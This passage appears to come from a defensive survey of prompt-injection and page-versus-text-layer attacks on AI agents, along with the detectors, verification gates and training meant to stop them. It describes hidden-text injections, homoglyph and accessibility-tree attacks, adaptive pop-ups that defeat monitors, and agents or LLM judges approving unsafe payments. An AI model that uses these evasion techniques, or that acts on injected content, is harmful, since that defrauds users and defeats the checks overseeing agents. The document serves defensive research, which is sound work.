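The OCR step can introduce its own errors, which depend on the software. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) finds that vision-language models may silently rewrite imperfect text because of the same knowledge of language that helps them read. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), which tested OCR on historical Uruguayan documents, found that such corrections were inconsistent. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes". The OCR program docTR didn't seem to correct spelling, but it sometimes misread the page. A model that silently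 corrects a typo on the page creates a false disagreement if the text layer contains the same typo, and hides a real one if the text layer doesn't.

### PhantomLint

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that looks for hidden instructions to language models in PDFs and web pages. The tool first uses a small model to compare the meaning of each block of extracted text with ten listed phrases, such as "give a positive review". If part of a block resembles a listed phrase, the tool renders the smallest area of the page that contains the block and runs OCR on it. It reports a hidden prompt if any words missing from the OCR result overlap with the part that resembled the phrase.

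The small area matters because a page may also discuss prompts in its visible text. Murray's paper quotes several, so OCR on a whole page could match a hidden prompt to one of the visible quotations.

This test doesn't depend on how an author hid the text. Words that are white, tiny or covered by a picture are all missing from the rendered image. Faint text is an exception, because OCR can sometimes read it. PhantomLint therefore blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR, which brings the output closer to what a reader would see.

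Murray first tested the tool on 26 synthetic documents that used nine ways of hiding text, and it found the hidden prompt in every one. The test of altered fonts used a font that drew every character as a blank, so it didn't cover the harder case where the page shows a different readable sentence. The tool also found the prompts in all 113 real documents that contained hidden ones, mostly CVs and research papers, and raised no alarm on six documents whose prompts were visible. Murray had found most of these documents by searching Google for common prompt wording, some of it identical to wording on the tool's own list, so the result is weaker evidence that the tool can detect prompts worded differently.

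To measure false alarms, Murray ran PhantomLint on the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025. It flagged three (0.092%), all false alarms caused by OCR failures, two on non-English letters and one on very small print. The conference's organisers had earlier reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none in the copies Murray downloaded. Authors had probably removed them by then, though PhantomLint could have missed some.

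The tool averaged 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, or nearly 62 hours for the whole conference. That may be fast enough for a conference with weeks to review submissions, but not for an assistant whose user is waiting for an answer.

PhantomLint would not protect the agent that pays the invoice. A wrong total doesn't resemble any phrase on the list, so the tool would never render that part of the page. Even if it did, it flags only extracted words that are missing from the image. It would not detect an extractor dropping the balance due or moving "Balance due" next to the wrong amount, because every extracted word would still be visible on the page.

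### Hidden text in 200,000 résumés

Searching only for instructions misses most of the hidden text that job applicants use. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden manipulation in about 1% of them. More than 90% of these cases contained no instruction, only material such as extra skills or invented experience. Some dated from 2019, before language models were common in hiring, when the likely target was keyword-matching software.

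The researchers built two detectors. One measures properties such as text size and contrast with the background, then uses a language model to judge whether the suspicious passages look deliberate. The other uses a vision-language model to compare the rendered pages with all the extracted text and find text that doesn't appear on the pages. Both detectors produced results for 62,029 résumés, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

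| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Found to be manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Measurements only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Full comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was about 86% for the detector based on measurements and 93% for the full comparison. But if the samples are representative, the full comparison caught only 77% of the roughly 724 manipulated résumés that the two detectors found together, while the detector based on measurements caught 94%. The full comparison also took 25 seconds per résumé instead of 1.35, cost over 100 times as much, and often timed out on résumés longer than about 20 pages.

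The detectors' mistakes had different causes. The measurements wrongly flagged decorative lettering, fragments of watermarks and unusual headers, while the vision-language model sometimes labeled plainly visible text as hidden. This probably explains why the detectors were so reliable when they agreed. But requiring agreement would have missed about 29% of the cases that at least one of them found.

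The number of résumés that both detectors missed is much less certain. A sample of 100 contained none, but the miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, or some 1,800 résumés, more than twice as many as the detectors found. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues therefore treat their 1% as a lower bound.

### Inspecting the file without rendering it

A scanner can save time by checking the file, without rendering it, for structures that could make the page and text differ, such as replacement text or incomplete font information. Liu and Ming built one that took under 0.3 seconds per academic PDF, while rendering and OCR took over 20 seconds on the same computer.

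The scanner detected all 25 kinds of mismatch in its developers' catalogue, but they had written its rules for those same 25 cases. The result confirms that the rules work as intended and gives almost no evidence about whether the scanner would detect other kinds. A slightly more independent test used seven samples from someone else's toolkit. The scanner flagged five and missed two, which used techniques outside its scope.

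Liu and Ming also ran the scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers to see how often it flagged ordinary documents.

| Possible problem | Web PDFs flagged | Academic papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Ambiguous reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Incomplete font information | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The 6.81% comes mostly from LaTeX, the typesetting system many scientists use, which often embeds fonts without the table that maps codes to characters. The researchers inspected 30 of the font warnings they had rated high-confidence, and all were harmless. They recommend using the scanner to choose which files to render and compare, not to block files by itself. At their speeds, rendering 10,000 papers would take about 56 hours. Scanning them all and rendering only the 7% with font warnings would take under five hours,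 but miss any mismatch the scanner's rules don't cover.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, tested whether software could learn to recognise hidden instructions from a PDF's structure. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions. The rest included harmless variants of the same documents, to stop a detector from succeeding by recognising quirks of the generator. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of attacks that a detector catches:

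F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On 2,919 test documents, two detectors that learned from structure alone had F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.65. A third of the documents contained an attack, so a program that flagged every document would also score 0.50. PromptGuard, a prompt-injection classifier that received only the extracted text, scored 0.39 and caught a quarter of the attacks. A hybrid that used both structure and text scored 0.96, catching 971 of 973 attacks and wrongly flagging 78 of 1,946 harmless documents.

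Another text-only detector got a perfect score, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian rejected the result because the detector had learned to recognise stock phrases and the fixed markers that the generator put around each hidden instruction for verification. The researchers removed known markers from the text before giving it to the hybrid, but the hybrid still did badly on some kinds of attack that it had not seen in training. For hidden acrostics, it rated the attack as more suspicious than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The benchmark also contains no scans or real-world documents.

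### Filters when nothing is hidden

Some extraction software removes text that a reader couldn't see. OpenDataLoader was the only extractor in Liu and Ming's tests that advertised built-in filters against prompt injection in PDFs, and it blocked three of the eleven kinds of hidden text. Kimi's service usually removed a hidden paragraph that stood alone, but it often kept a few hidden characters attached to a visible reference code, and those characters were enough to change the answer.

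Better filters of this type could still address only those 11 kinds. The other 14 may contain no hidden passage to remove, and OpenDataLoader let through three of these as well. The invoice's total is visible and in an ordinary font, so nothing about it would trigger a filter, even though the text layer gives a different number. Catching this requires comparing the text layer with the rendered page.

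### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company receives 10,000 documents, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious documents and flags 2% of the honest ones. On average, it will raise 9.5 correct alarms and 199.8 false ones, because 2% of 9,990 is 199.8. The share of alarms that are correct is:

9.5 / (9.5 + 199.8) ≈ 4.5%

An employee who investigates the alarms will therefore find about 21 honest documents for every malicious one, and may start dismissing alarms without looking. Catching all 10 malicious documents instead of 95% of them would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate to PhantomLint's 0.092% would raise it to about 51%.

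The false alarms would come from the honest disagreements in section one, such as misread scans, outdated screen-reader labels and badly exported ligatures, and from the detector's own OCR errors. They would also tend to recur. A supplier whose invoice template uses very small print could set off the same alarm every month, making staff more likely to approve its invoices out of habit.

When few documents are malicious, most of a detector's alarms can be false. In the *CrackedPDFs* benchmark, where a third of the documents contained attacks, 93% of the hybrid detector's alarms were correct. With the same error rates and 10 attacks in 10,000 documents, only 2.4% would be. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found the same problem when they tested existing text-based detectors on 10,000 résumés, 1% of which were manipulated. DataSentinel caught 87% of the manipulated résumés, but fewer than 1% of its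 alarms were correct because it flagged nearly everything.

Malicious pages are even rarer on the open web. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of prompt injection and confirmed instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. The detector in the example would raise roughly 2,600 false alarms for each of these pages it caught. Even an exact phrase match was weak evidence, because fewer than half of the 27,860 matches were real instructions. The rest included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

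Hidden text that a detector correctly flags also isn't necessarily malicious. Many of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed came from website owners trying to protect their content or identify AI visitors. Agarwal and colleagues added a hidden instruction to every ICML 2026 submission, so a perfect hidden-text detector would have flagged every paper.

### When the attacker adapts

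Tests on a fixed set of attacks can also overstate how well a detector would work against someone trying to get past it. In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues measured the difference in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. They tested web agents on pages with deceptive pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again. The pop-ups looked ordinary, and the harmful destinations of their buttons were in the page's code but not in the screenshot.

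The table shows how often the attack succeeded against an agent that worked from screenshots. WARD-2B is a model trained to recognise malicious pages, SnapGuard looks for signs of an attack in the screenshot, and DeAction checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task. In-Context Defense gives the agent examples of how to respond safely.

| Defence | Older pop-ups with openly harmful instructions | New pop-ups, fixed | New pop-ups, adapted to the defence |
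|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 92.0% | Not applicable |
| WARD-2B | 0.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 17.3% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 32.7% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 0.0% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

The first column comes from a smaller test that counted only the agent's first click, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others. The two columns for new pop-ups used the same tasks and harmful destinations. WARD-2B stopped all of the older attacks but almost none of the new ones, even before anyone adapted them. SnapGuard seemed to handle the fixed pop-ups well, but nearly all its alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, and it lost most of its protection once the attacker adapted.

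The main agent used a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The adapted pages also worked on two other open models, but the benchmark did not include the leading commercial ones. Most of the defences don't compare a page's appearance with its text, so the success rates can't be assumed to apply to tools like PhantomLint. Neither Murray nor Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested their detectors against an attacker who adapts, so their detection rates may not hold against one.

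Retraining WARD-2B on the new attack pages reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but the retrained detector also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups shown to the screenshot agent. For an agent that also received a list of the page's elements, it flagged 77%. If one in every 1,000 pop-ups were malicious and the detector caught them all, the 39% rate would mean nearly 390 false alarms for each correct one.

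## Requiring several channels to support an action

The detectors in section six examine a whole document and raise an alarm if anything looks wrong. Another approach is to wait until an agent proposes an action, then check only the facts on which that action depends. A disagreement over the invoice's total would then raise an alarm, but the misspelled "descripton" would not, because no payment depends on it.

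In *Hallucination as Exploit* (May 2026), Zhang, Zheng and Yang describe a system they call an evidence-carrying agent. It is a multi-channel check, a safeguard that consults two or more channels before accepting a claim or allowing an action. They are concerned that a model may act on a false belief about a page, whether an attacker planted the belief or the model misread something.

### One payment, step by step

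Suppose the supplier posts its invoice on a web page instead of sending a PDF. The screen shows a total of $1,250, but the DOM contains $7,250. The user has told the agent to pay the invoice, and the model reads the DOM and proposes a payment of $7,250.

The system first looks up the schema for that type of action, a fixed list of facts that must hold before the agent may proceed. A fact belongs on the list if changing it alone would change the correct decision. The paper's schema for a click requires that a button with the stated label exists at the stated position, that the label fits the user's task, and that the content comes from a safe source. For an email, the recipient must be trusted, the user must have intended the message, and any attachment must be permitted. The other three schemas cover typing, opening a link and extracting data. None is specific to payments, but a schema for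 paying the invoice would presumably require that the user asked for the payment, that the account belongs to the supplier, and that the amount is the total shown on the page.

Three verifiers, which are ordinary programs rather than language models, then look for evidence. One parses the DOM, one runs OCR on the screen and one reads the accessibility tree. Each issues certificates recording what it found, where, when and with what confidence. A certificate also carries a trust label based on provenance, meaning where the content came from and who controlled it. An OCR certificate for the words "Pay Vendor A" would confirm that the words are on the screen but label them untrusted, because anyone could have put them there. On the invoice, the OCR verifier would report $1,250 and the DOM verifier $7,250.

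Finally, a fixed rule called the gate compares the certificates with the schema. It allows the action if suitable certificates support every fact on the list. If the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, it asks the user. It blocks the action if the evidence contradicts it or the required provenance is missing. Here the screen contradicts the proposed $7,250, so the gate should block the payment. The gate doesn't work out which total is correct, so it should also block a payment of $1,250, which the DOM contradicts.

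Agreement between the channels isn't enough by itself, because a fraudster's account number could appear identically on the screen, in the DOM and in the accessibility tree. The system therefore bases trust on sources outside the page's content: the user's instruction, the browser's record of the page's origin, and lists of approved addresses that the page's author can't edit. Zhang, Zheng and Yang also recommend that a person confirm any financial transfer, so even a payment that passed the gate would need approval.

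### Why the model's word doesn't count

The gate ignores any explanation the model gives for why it thinks the payment is correct. If the model took $7,250 from the DOM, its explanation will probably repeat that figure, and counting the explanation as support would count one error twice. Many companies have a similar rule that the employee who requests a payment can't also approve it.

Telling the model to be careful is a weaker safeguard. Zhang, Zheng and Yang converted six existing benchmarks into 7,488 recorded decisions, of which 4,805 were unsafe. With only a safety instruction in its prompt, the agent carried out 51% of the unsafe actions that involved a planted command and 86% of those that didn't. This gap fits the distinction in section one between commands and false facts, but the second group came entirely from one benchmark, so the tasks also differed in other ways.

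They also tried using GPT-5.4 as a judge that approved or rejected each action. Although its instructions warned that web pages and emails might contain attacks, the judge approved 99% of the unsafe actions in a set of 500 tasks. Other versions were each tested on 200 tasks. Giving the judge the same list of facts as the gate reduced the figure to 91%, and making it quote evidence for each fact reduced it to 85%. A majority vote of five answers gave 88%. Asking the judge to reconsider gave the lowest figure, 79%, but that version approved only 71% of the honest actions.

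The gate had an advantage in these comparisons because it received trust labels that the judge had to infer. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.7 read 150 claims without their labels, classified each one's support as trusted, untrusted or absent, and agreed with the recorded answer a third of the time. This is good evidence that provenance can't be recovered from a claim's wording, but it doesn't show how well a judge would do if given the labels.

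Another GPT-5.4 judge, built to check actions against the user's instructions, approved none of 40 ordinary unsafe actions but 7 of 30 designed to exploit its reasoning. It did worst when the user had named a plausible but untrusted site, as in a request to pay a bill at edison-billing.com. The judge approved that payment on the grounds that the user had asked for it, while the gate blocked it because the site wasn't on its approved list. The gate would also block payment to a genuine biller that nobody had added to the list.

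Other researchers give the model's output a limited role. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) proposes a guard that checks both the image of the item an agent is about to click and the agent's stated reason for clicking it. The reason can reveal a dangerous intention even when the button looks harmless. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026) studies interfaces whose design steers agents towards granting more permission than a task needs. In its method, the agent lists the available permissions as text, and a separate verifier judges them without seeing the screenshot, so the layout can't directly influence the verifier. Across three agents, this gave correct permissions in 96% to 100% of cases and completed 98% to 100% of tasks. Withholding a channel from a verifier can evidently help when that channel is what steers the agent, although this verifier still depends on the agent to list the options accurately.

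### Three ways past the gate

Zhang, Zheng and Yang give an upper limit on the probability that an unsupported claim gets an action allowed:

P(wrongly allowed) ≤ δ(schema) + δ(implementation) + Σ ε(p)

The first term is the probability that the schema omits a fact that matters, and the second is the probability that a software fault lets an action bypass the gate. The last term adds up the false acceptance rates for the unsupported facts. A false acceptance rate is the share of false or unsupported claims that a check accepts.

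If the probabilities were 2% for a schema omission, 0.5% for a software fault and 1% for each of two false facts, the limit would be 4.5%. This formula doesn't require the errors to be independent. It is also cautious, because an action with two false facts on its list passes only if the verifiers wrongly support both.

Schema omissions could easily be the largest term. The click schema doesn't mention an amount, so an agent that pays by clicking "Approve" could satisfy it while approving the wrong total. Zhang, Zheng and Yang asked GPT-5.4 to write schemas for 12 new tools and compared them with 50 facts that experts had listed. The schemas contained 46% of the facts under strict matching and 88% when facts with similar meanings were grouped. Automated attacks on the schemas exposed further omissions, and repairing these raised the 88% to 96%. Experts then supplied the rest, bringing coverage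 to 100% of the listed facts, though the list itself could be incomplete.

### When error rates multiply

The case for consulting several channels is that a claim has to fool all of them. If m verifiers check the same fact, the paper gives this limit on the probability that they all wrongly accept it:

ε(all) ≤ ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₘ

For three verifiers that each wrongly accept 10% of false claims, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The paper states this limit "under pairwise independence", meaning that for any two verifiers, knowing whether one was fooled doesn't help predict whether the other was. That is enough for two verifiers, but with three or more the product requires mutual independence, in which even knowing the results of several verifiers doesn't help predict the rest.

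The table illustrates the difference with 10,000 false claims. In both columns, each verifier accepts 1,000 of the claims, and any two verifiers both accept 100, as pairwise independence requires.

| Verifiers fooled | Claims, if mutually independent | Claims, in one pairwise independent case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,290 | 7,200 |
| Exactly one | 2,430 | 2,700 |
| Exactly two | 270 | 0 |
| All three | 10 | 100 |

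In the last column, any claim that fools two verifiers also fools the third, so all three accept 1% of false claims, ten times the product of their individual rates. A formula discussed in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) shows that 1% is the maximum possible under pairwise independence in this example. An auditor who tested the verifiers only in pairs would find no dependence and could underestimate the risk tenfold.

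If the verifiers are not independent at all, the result can be much worse. When the same 10% of claims fool all three, an agent that requires them to agree still accepts that 10%, as it would with one verifier. It also has three certificates for each of those false claims, which could make it, or a person reading the log, more confident than one certificate would.

The rule for combining the verifiers matters as well. Suppose each one also fails to support 5% of honest claims, perhaps because of small print or a badly labelled page. If all the errors are mutually independent, the rates are:

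| Rule | False claims accepted | Honest claims blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three must accept | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| At least two must accept | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Any one may accept | 27.1% | 0.01% |

The 14.3% is 1 − 0.95³, and the 27.1% is 1 − 0.9³. A company that checked one total on each of 10,000 honest invoices would block about 1,430 of them under the strictest rule. If approval from any one verifier were enough, the company would block almost none of them, but a false claim would have three chances to succeed, so adding channels under that rule makes the agent easier to fool.

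The paper's rule for provenance doesn't exactly match any of these rows. The gate accepts a source if at least one verifier labels it trusted and none labels it untrusted, so a verifier that finds nothing doesn't count against the source. This avoids blocking an honest page just because it lacks a useful accessibility tree. But if only one of three installed verifiers returns a label, the false acceptance rate is that verifier's own, and the other two add no protection.

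### Attacks on the verifiers

Zhang, Zheng and Yang tested the verifiers by attacking each one directly, with 100 examples of each type of attack. At first, 15% of the attacks passed the gate. To strengthen the verifiers, the researchers made the system check the DOM's claims about where content came from, look for confusable characters using the Unicode standard from section two, compare accessibility entries with the DOM, and compare the appearance of rendered text to catch homoglyphs that OCR would read as ordinary letters.

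| Attack | Verifier fooled before | Verifier fooled after | Passed the gate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| False origin in the DOM | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Homoglyphs in stored text | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Homoglyphs in rendered text | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, without the appearance check | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accessibility entry with no real counterpart | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, without the DOM comparison | 100% | 100% | 25% |
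| False trust markings, roles or names in the accessibility tree | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With all four changes in place, none of 1,700 attacks passed the gate. Some of these attack types were added to the test only during the hardening, so the 15% and the zero are for different sets of attacks. The paper also reports an overall rate of 1.3% for 1,900 attacks, including 200 run with a fix left out. That rate matches the 25 invented accessibility entries that passed, but the results table also lists 100 rendered homoglyphs that passed, and counting both would give 6.6%.

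Zhang, Zheng and Yang designed the fixes for these particular attacks, so the zero shows that the fixes worked, but not that the verifiers would resist new attacks. The two rows with a fix left out show how much protection the other channels gave. Without the appearance check, every rendered homoglyph passed the gate, so the other channels gave no protection. Without the DOM comparison, the remaining channels stopped three-quarters of the invented accessibility entries.

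In the last row, false trust markings, roles and names fooled the accessibility verifier every time, even after the hardening, but the other channels kept all of these attacks from passing the gate. The overall design worked, but with one fewer effective check. Against such an attack, the accessibility verifier's false acceptance rate is 100%, so the product of the rates in the earlier example rises from 0.1% to 1%, the same as with two verifiers.

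*VeriCUA* (2026), a system for checking the work of computer-using agents, also treats an agent's own claims as mere assertions. However, it labels anything read from the accessibility tree "attested", as it does the contents of files. This may be reasonable when nobody is tampering with the tree. The red-team results suggest that the label should depend on both which program read the content and who could have changed it.

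### Attacking two channels at once

Zhang, Zheng and Yang also attacked channels in pairs. None of their 300 attacks on pairs of strengthened channels passed the gate. They then left both verifiers without the relevant fix and combined false trust markings in the accessibility tree with rendered homoglyphs. All 100 of these attacks passed.

The researchers describe these results as matching the product formula, since 0 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1. But the formula always holds when each verifier is fooled either always or never, whether or not the errors are related. To test for independence, they would need to use attacks that fool each verifier some of the time and count how often the verifiers fail on the same examples. Errors may well coincide in practice, since one edit to a page can change what several verifiers read.

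The result supports the paper's practical conclusion that each verifier has to be hard to fool by itself. Adding a second channel did not improve security when an attacker could reliably fool both.

Another test targeted the software that turns recorded information into certificates. Altering the content with homoglyphs, invisible characters or different encodings failed in all 493 attempts. Removing or renaming fields in the metadata, the descriptive information stored with the content, succeeded in 428 of 600 attempts. Zhang, Zheng and Yang note that an attacker would already need control of the system's infrastructure to do this, but a developer who takes metadata from an outside service might unknowingly give an attacker that control. The safest response to a missing field is to treat the provenance as unknown and refuse to proceed.

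### Synthetic tasks and a small browser trial

The strongest evidence for consulting several channels comes from a test of the whole system on 200 invented tasks. Sixty were honest, 70 contained planted instructions, and 70 were designed to create a false belief without giving an instruction. When the system consulted only one channel, 40% of the false-belief attacks passed the gate. When it consulted all the channels, none of the 140 attacks passed and the agent completed every honest task. Extracting and checking the evidence took under 200 milliseconds per task.

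A result of 0 out of 140 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7% at the 95% confidence level. That range applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. The same team wrote the tasks and built the defence, and a real attacker would look for whatever the team had overlooked in both.

Attackers who adapt are a particular concern because several defences in section six failed once the attacker adjusted to them. Zhang, Zheng and Yang simulated 200 tasks in which the attacker saw each refusal and could try up to five more times, by rewording the request or changing strategy. None of the attacks succeeded, compared with 47% against an undefended agent. But the simulation used four families of attack and verifiers that the team had already strengthened, so it didn't include an attacker searching for a new way to fool a verifier.

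The system also allowed none of the 4,805 unsafe actions from existing benchmarks, but that test assumed that every certificate was correct, so a gate that blocks any action without the right certificates would block them all by design. The same limitation largely applies to an audit of 500 tasks containing 1,103 unsupported claims. All of these claims led to an unsafe action in the undefended agent, 547 did when the agent had a safety instruction, and none did with the gate. These tests confirm that the rule works as written but provide little new evidence about the verifiers.

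A more realistic test used 120 tasks in Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on. The attacks included look-alike domain names, fake government portals and cryptocurrency scams. The gate stopped all 85 unsafe actions, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 4.3%. It allowed 30 of the 35 honest actions and referred the other five to the user because it couldn't verify the websites' domains. Long sessions on real websites remain untested.

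### What happens after a refusal

The five referred actions seem a small drawback, but other experiments show that refusals can become common when the channels often disagree. In one test, the gate still blocked every unsafe action when either OCR or accessibility evidence was removed, but the completion rate for honest tasks fell to 67%. A page that a verifier can't read properly may have the same effect.

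The study of agents and screenshots described in section five, co-written by two of the three researchers, includes a check inspired by the certificate system. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave four open models simple browser tasks and made the page's structure conflict with the screen. Some conflicts involved stale elements, which were listed in the structure but no longer visible. The check cropped the screenshot around the element an agent was about to click and blocked the click if the image didn't show the intended target.

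Without a defence, the agents clicked stale elements in 69% to 95% of cases. The check eliminated these errors but refused 59% to 77% of the actions in which the channels conflicted. The agents still failed 79% to 99% of the tasks, about as many as before. When the researchers instead swapped the text labels of visible elements, the agents still clicked the wrong element in 22% to 38% of cases.

When a check failed, a second method searched the screen for an element that did show the target. Clicks on stale elements rose slightly, to between 3% and 7%, but task failures fell to between 46% and 66%. The method needed about two extra queries per action. It is probably the better choice for ordinary navigation, but it assumes that the screen is right, so it would be a poor way to check the invoice if someone had altered the visible total.

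A system can also reduce refusals by accepting more than one form of evidence. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes software that fixes the acceptable routes to each conclusion before any checking starts. For example, a software vulnerability report might qualify for investigation if it has either a severity rating and a reviewed advisory, or a link to a published advisory. If one route fails, the agent can try another, but it can't invent an easier one. On 480 tasks, an agent that had only seen the requirements reported unjustified conclusions 26.7% of the time, while the full system reported none. This result depends on correct requirements and exact checks. If the checks can be fooled, each additional route gives a false claim another chance to be accepted, as with the rule that requires approval from only one verifier.

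Asking the user to decide creates another opportunity for deception. The user might approve a payment after seeing $1,250 on the screen, while the agent submits $7,250. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) addresses this by tying each approval to the exact action that the system will carry out. Its formal analysis assumes a hostile agent that chooses every action, target, amount and explanation. Its computer-checked proofs show that, under stated assumptions, the system carries out an action only if the user approved that same action beforehand, and at most once per approval. For the invoice, the confirmation would have to show $7,250, so the user could notice that it differs from the amount on the page.

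## When one attacker controls every channel

Zhang and colleagues' evidence-carrying agent would block the $7,250 payment in section seven because the screen showed $1,250. Suppose the company still owes $1,250, but a fraudster takes control of the supplier's invoice page and changes the total in its markup. The browser then displays $7,250, and the DOM and the accessibility tree also contain $7,250, so a check that only looks for disagreement between them will not detect the fraud.

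Consulting more channels can leave the agent worse off than reading the page once. If several channels repeat a falsehood, the agent may become more confident in it, an effect called amplification.

### Counting one report twice

Suppose the agent initially gives a 50% chance that the company owes $7,250, and that a channel reports such a total nine times as often when it is true as when it is false. Bayes' theorem says to multiply the odds by nine:

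odds after the report = odds before the report × 9

The screenshot raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. If the agent then finds the same total in the DOM and counts it as an independent report, it multiplies by nine again and gets 81:1, or 98.8%. Doing the same with the accessibility tree gives 729:1, or 99.9%. An agent that pays only when it is at least 95% sure would hold the invoice after checking one channel and pay it after checking two, even though the second channel added no new information.

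It is a mistake to use nine for the DOM, because the correct multiplier depends on how likely the DOM is to contain $7,250 given that the screen already shows it. If the browser drew the screen from the DOM, the DOM will contain that figure whether or not the company owes it, so the multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at 90%.

Many reports are partly correlated, which puts them between perfect copies and fully independent reports. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested how well language models handle these cases. In each puzzle, two sources each gave three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied the correlation between reports from the same source, told the models how strong it was, and calculated the exact probability that a perfect reasoner would give. The table shows how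 many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source should count as, and how many Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as.

| Correlation between reports | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Starting from 50%, one of these reports justifies 65% confidence, and two copies of it should add nothing. Counting the original and its copies as 2.9 independent reports raises confidence to about 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made almost no errors at any level of correlation, so a model can avoid double counting when it knows how its sources are related.

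An instruction to count each source only once nearly eliminated Haiku's error when the reports were copies. When the reports were independent, the same instruction more than tripled Haiku's error because it made the model discard good evidence. It also made Opus and Sol worse at every level except perfect copying. The right instruction therefore depends on how the inputs are related. An agent's designer usually knows this, but the information may not be available to the model.

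*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used a more natural setting, in which models judged news reports containing false claims about invented people. When three outlets carried the same report instead of one, Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of the false claims, up from 6%, and phi4 accepted 90%, up from 21%. A note explaining that all three were reprints of one wire story did not significantly change either model's acceptance rate, but it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76% to zero.

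Gemini did worse when the three reports used different wording. It accepted every lie, and still accepted 36% when a note identified the reports as rewrites of one story. Varied wording may be closer to what a web agent sees, since a screenshot, a DOM and an accessibility tree present the same claim in different forms. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that a general warning to consider credibility and repetition weakened models' bias towards repeated claims, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of the sources.

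### Three views of one page

The browser derives the screenshot, DOM and accessibility tree from the same page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) points out that agents have borrowed these views from others: screenshots were designed for people, the DOM for scripts and the accessibility tree for assistive technology. Their designers never intended them as independent checks on whether a page is truthful. Running OCR on the screenshot adds another reading of the page without adding another source.

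Agreement between the two channels still helps establish what the page contains. If OCR misreads a 1 as a 7, the DOM will probably still contain the 1, so a match is good evidence that the agent read the total correctly. A match also helps rule out tampering by an attacker who can alter only one channel. But it is not evidence that the company owes the money, because whoever wrote the total could have written a false one.

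An attacker can reach every channel without owning the site. According to measurements that Iqbal cites, 92% of web pages include third-party material, and the median site among the top thousand includes material from 66 third parties. An advertisement or a customer's review can appear in the screenshot, the DOM and the accessibility tree alongside the site's own content. Once the agent's software has turned the page into plain text or a single image, the model has no reliable way to tell third-party content from the site's own.

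### Training an agent to resist

*Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which one edit to a page changes both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. For example, a fake pop-up asking the user to verify a password appears in both, with the same message. The researchers gave an agent invented sensitive information, such as passwords, and counted an attack as successful if the agent revealed it.

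On MiniWob++, a collection of small browser tasks, attacks succeeded 24.1% of the time when they altered only the text, 34.4% when they altered only the image and 35.7% when they altered both. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between text and image to safety training that focuses on text. The gap may not hold for other agents, because models' preference for text or images varies with the model and the task (see section five).

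Adding matching text to a false image raised the attack's success rate by only 1.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence that combining the channels strengthens an attack, but better evidence that a second channel offers little protection when the attacker controls it too.

The researchers then trained Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, in three stages. It first learned to imitate a larger model completing the tasks. It was then trained on examples from attacked pages, which paired the correct action with task-focused reasoning that never mentioned the attack. In the last stage, the agent and an attacker model were trained against each other through reinforcement learning, so the agent faced new attacks as it improved.

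They tested the result on unfamiliar MiniWob++ tasks and on 100 more realistic tasks from VisualWebArena. A task counted as complete only if the agent finished it without a security breach.

| Defence | MiniWob++: attacks succeeded | MiniWob++: tasks completed | VisualWebArena: attacks succeeded | VisualWebArena: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| Safety prompt | 7.4% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
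| Three-stage training | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |
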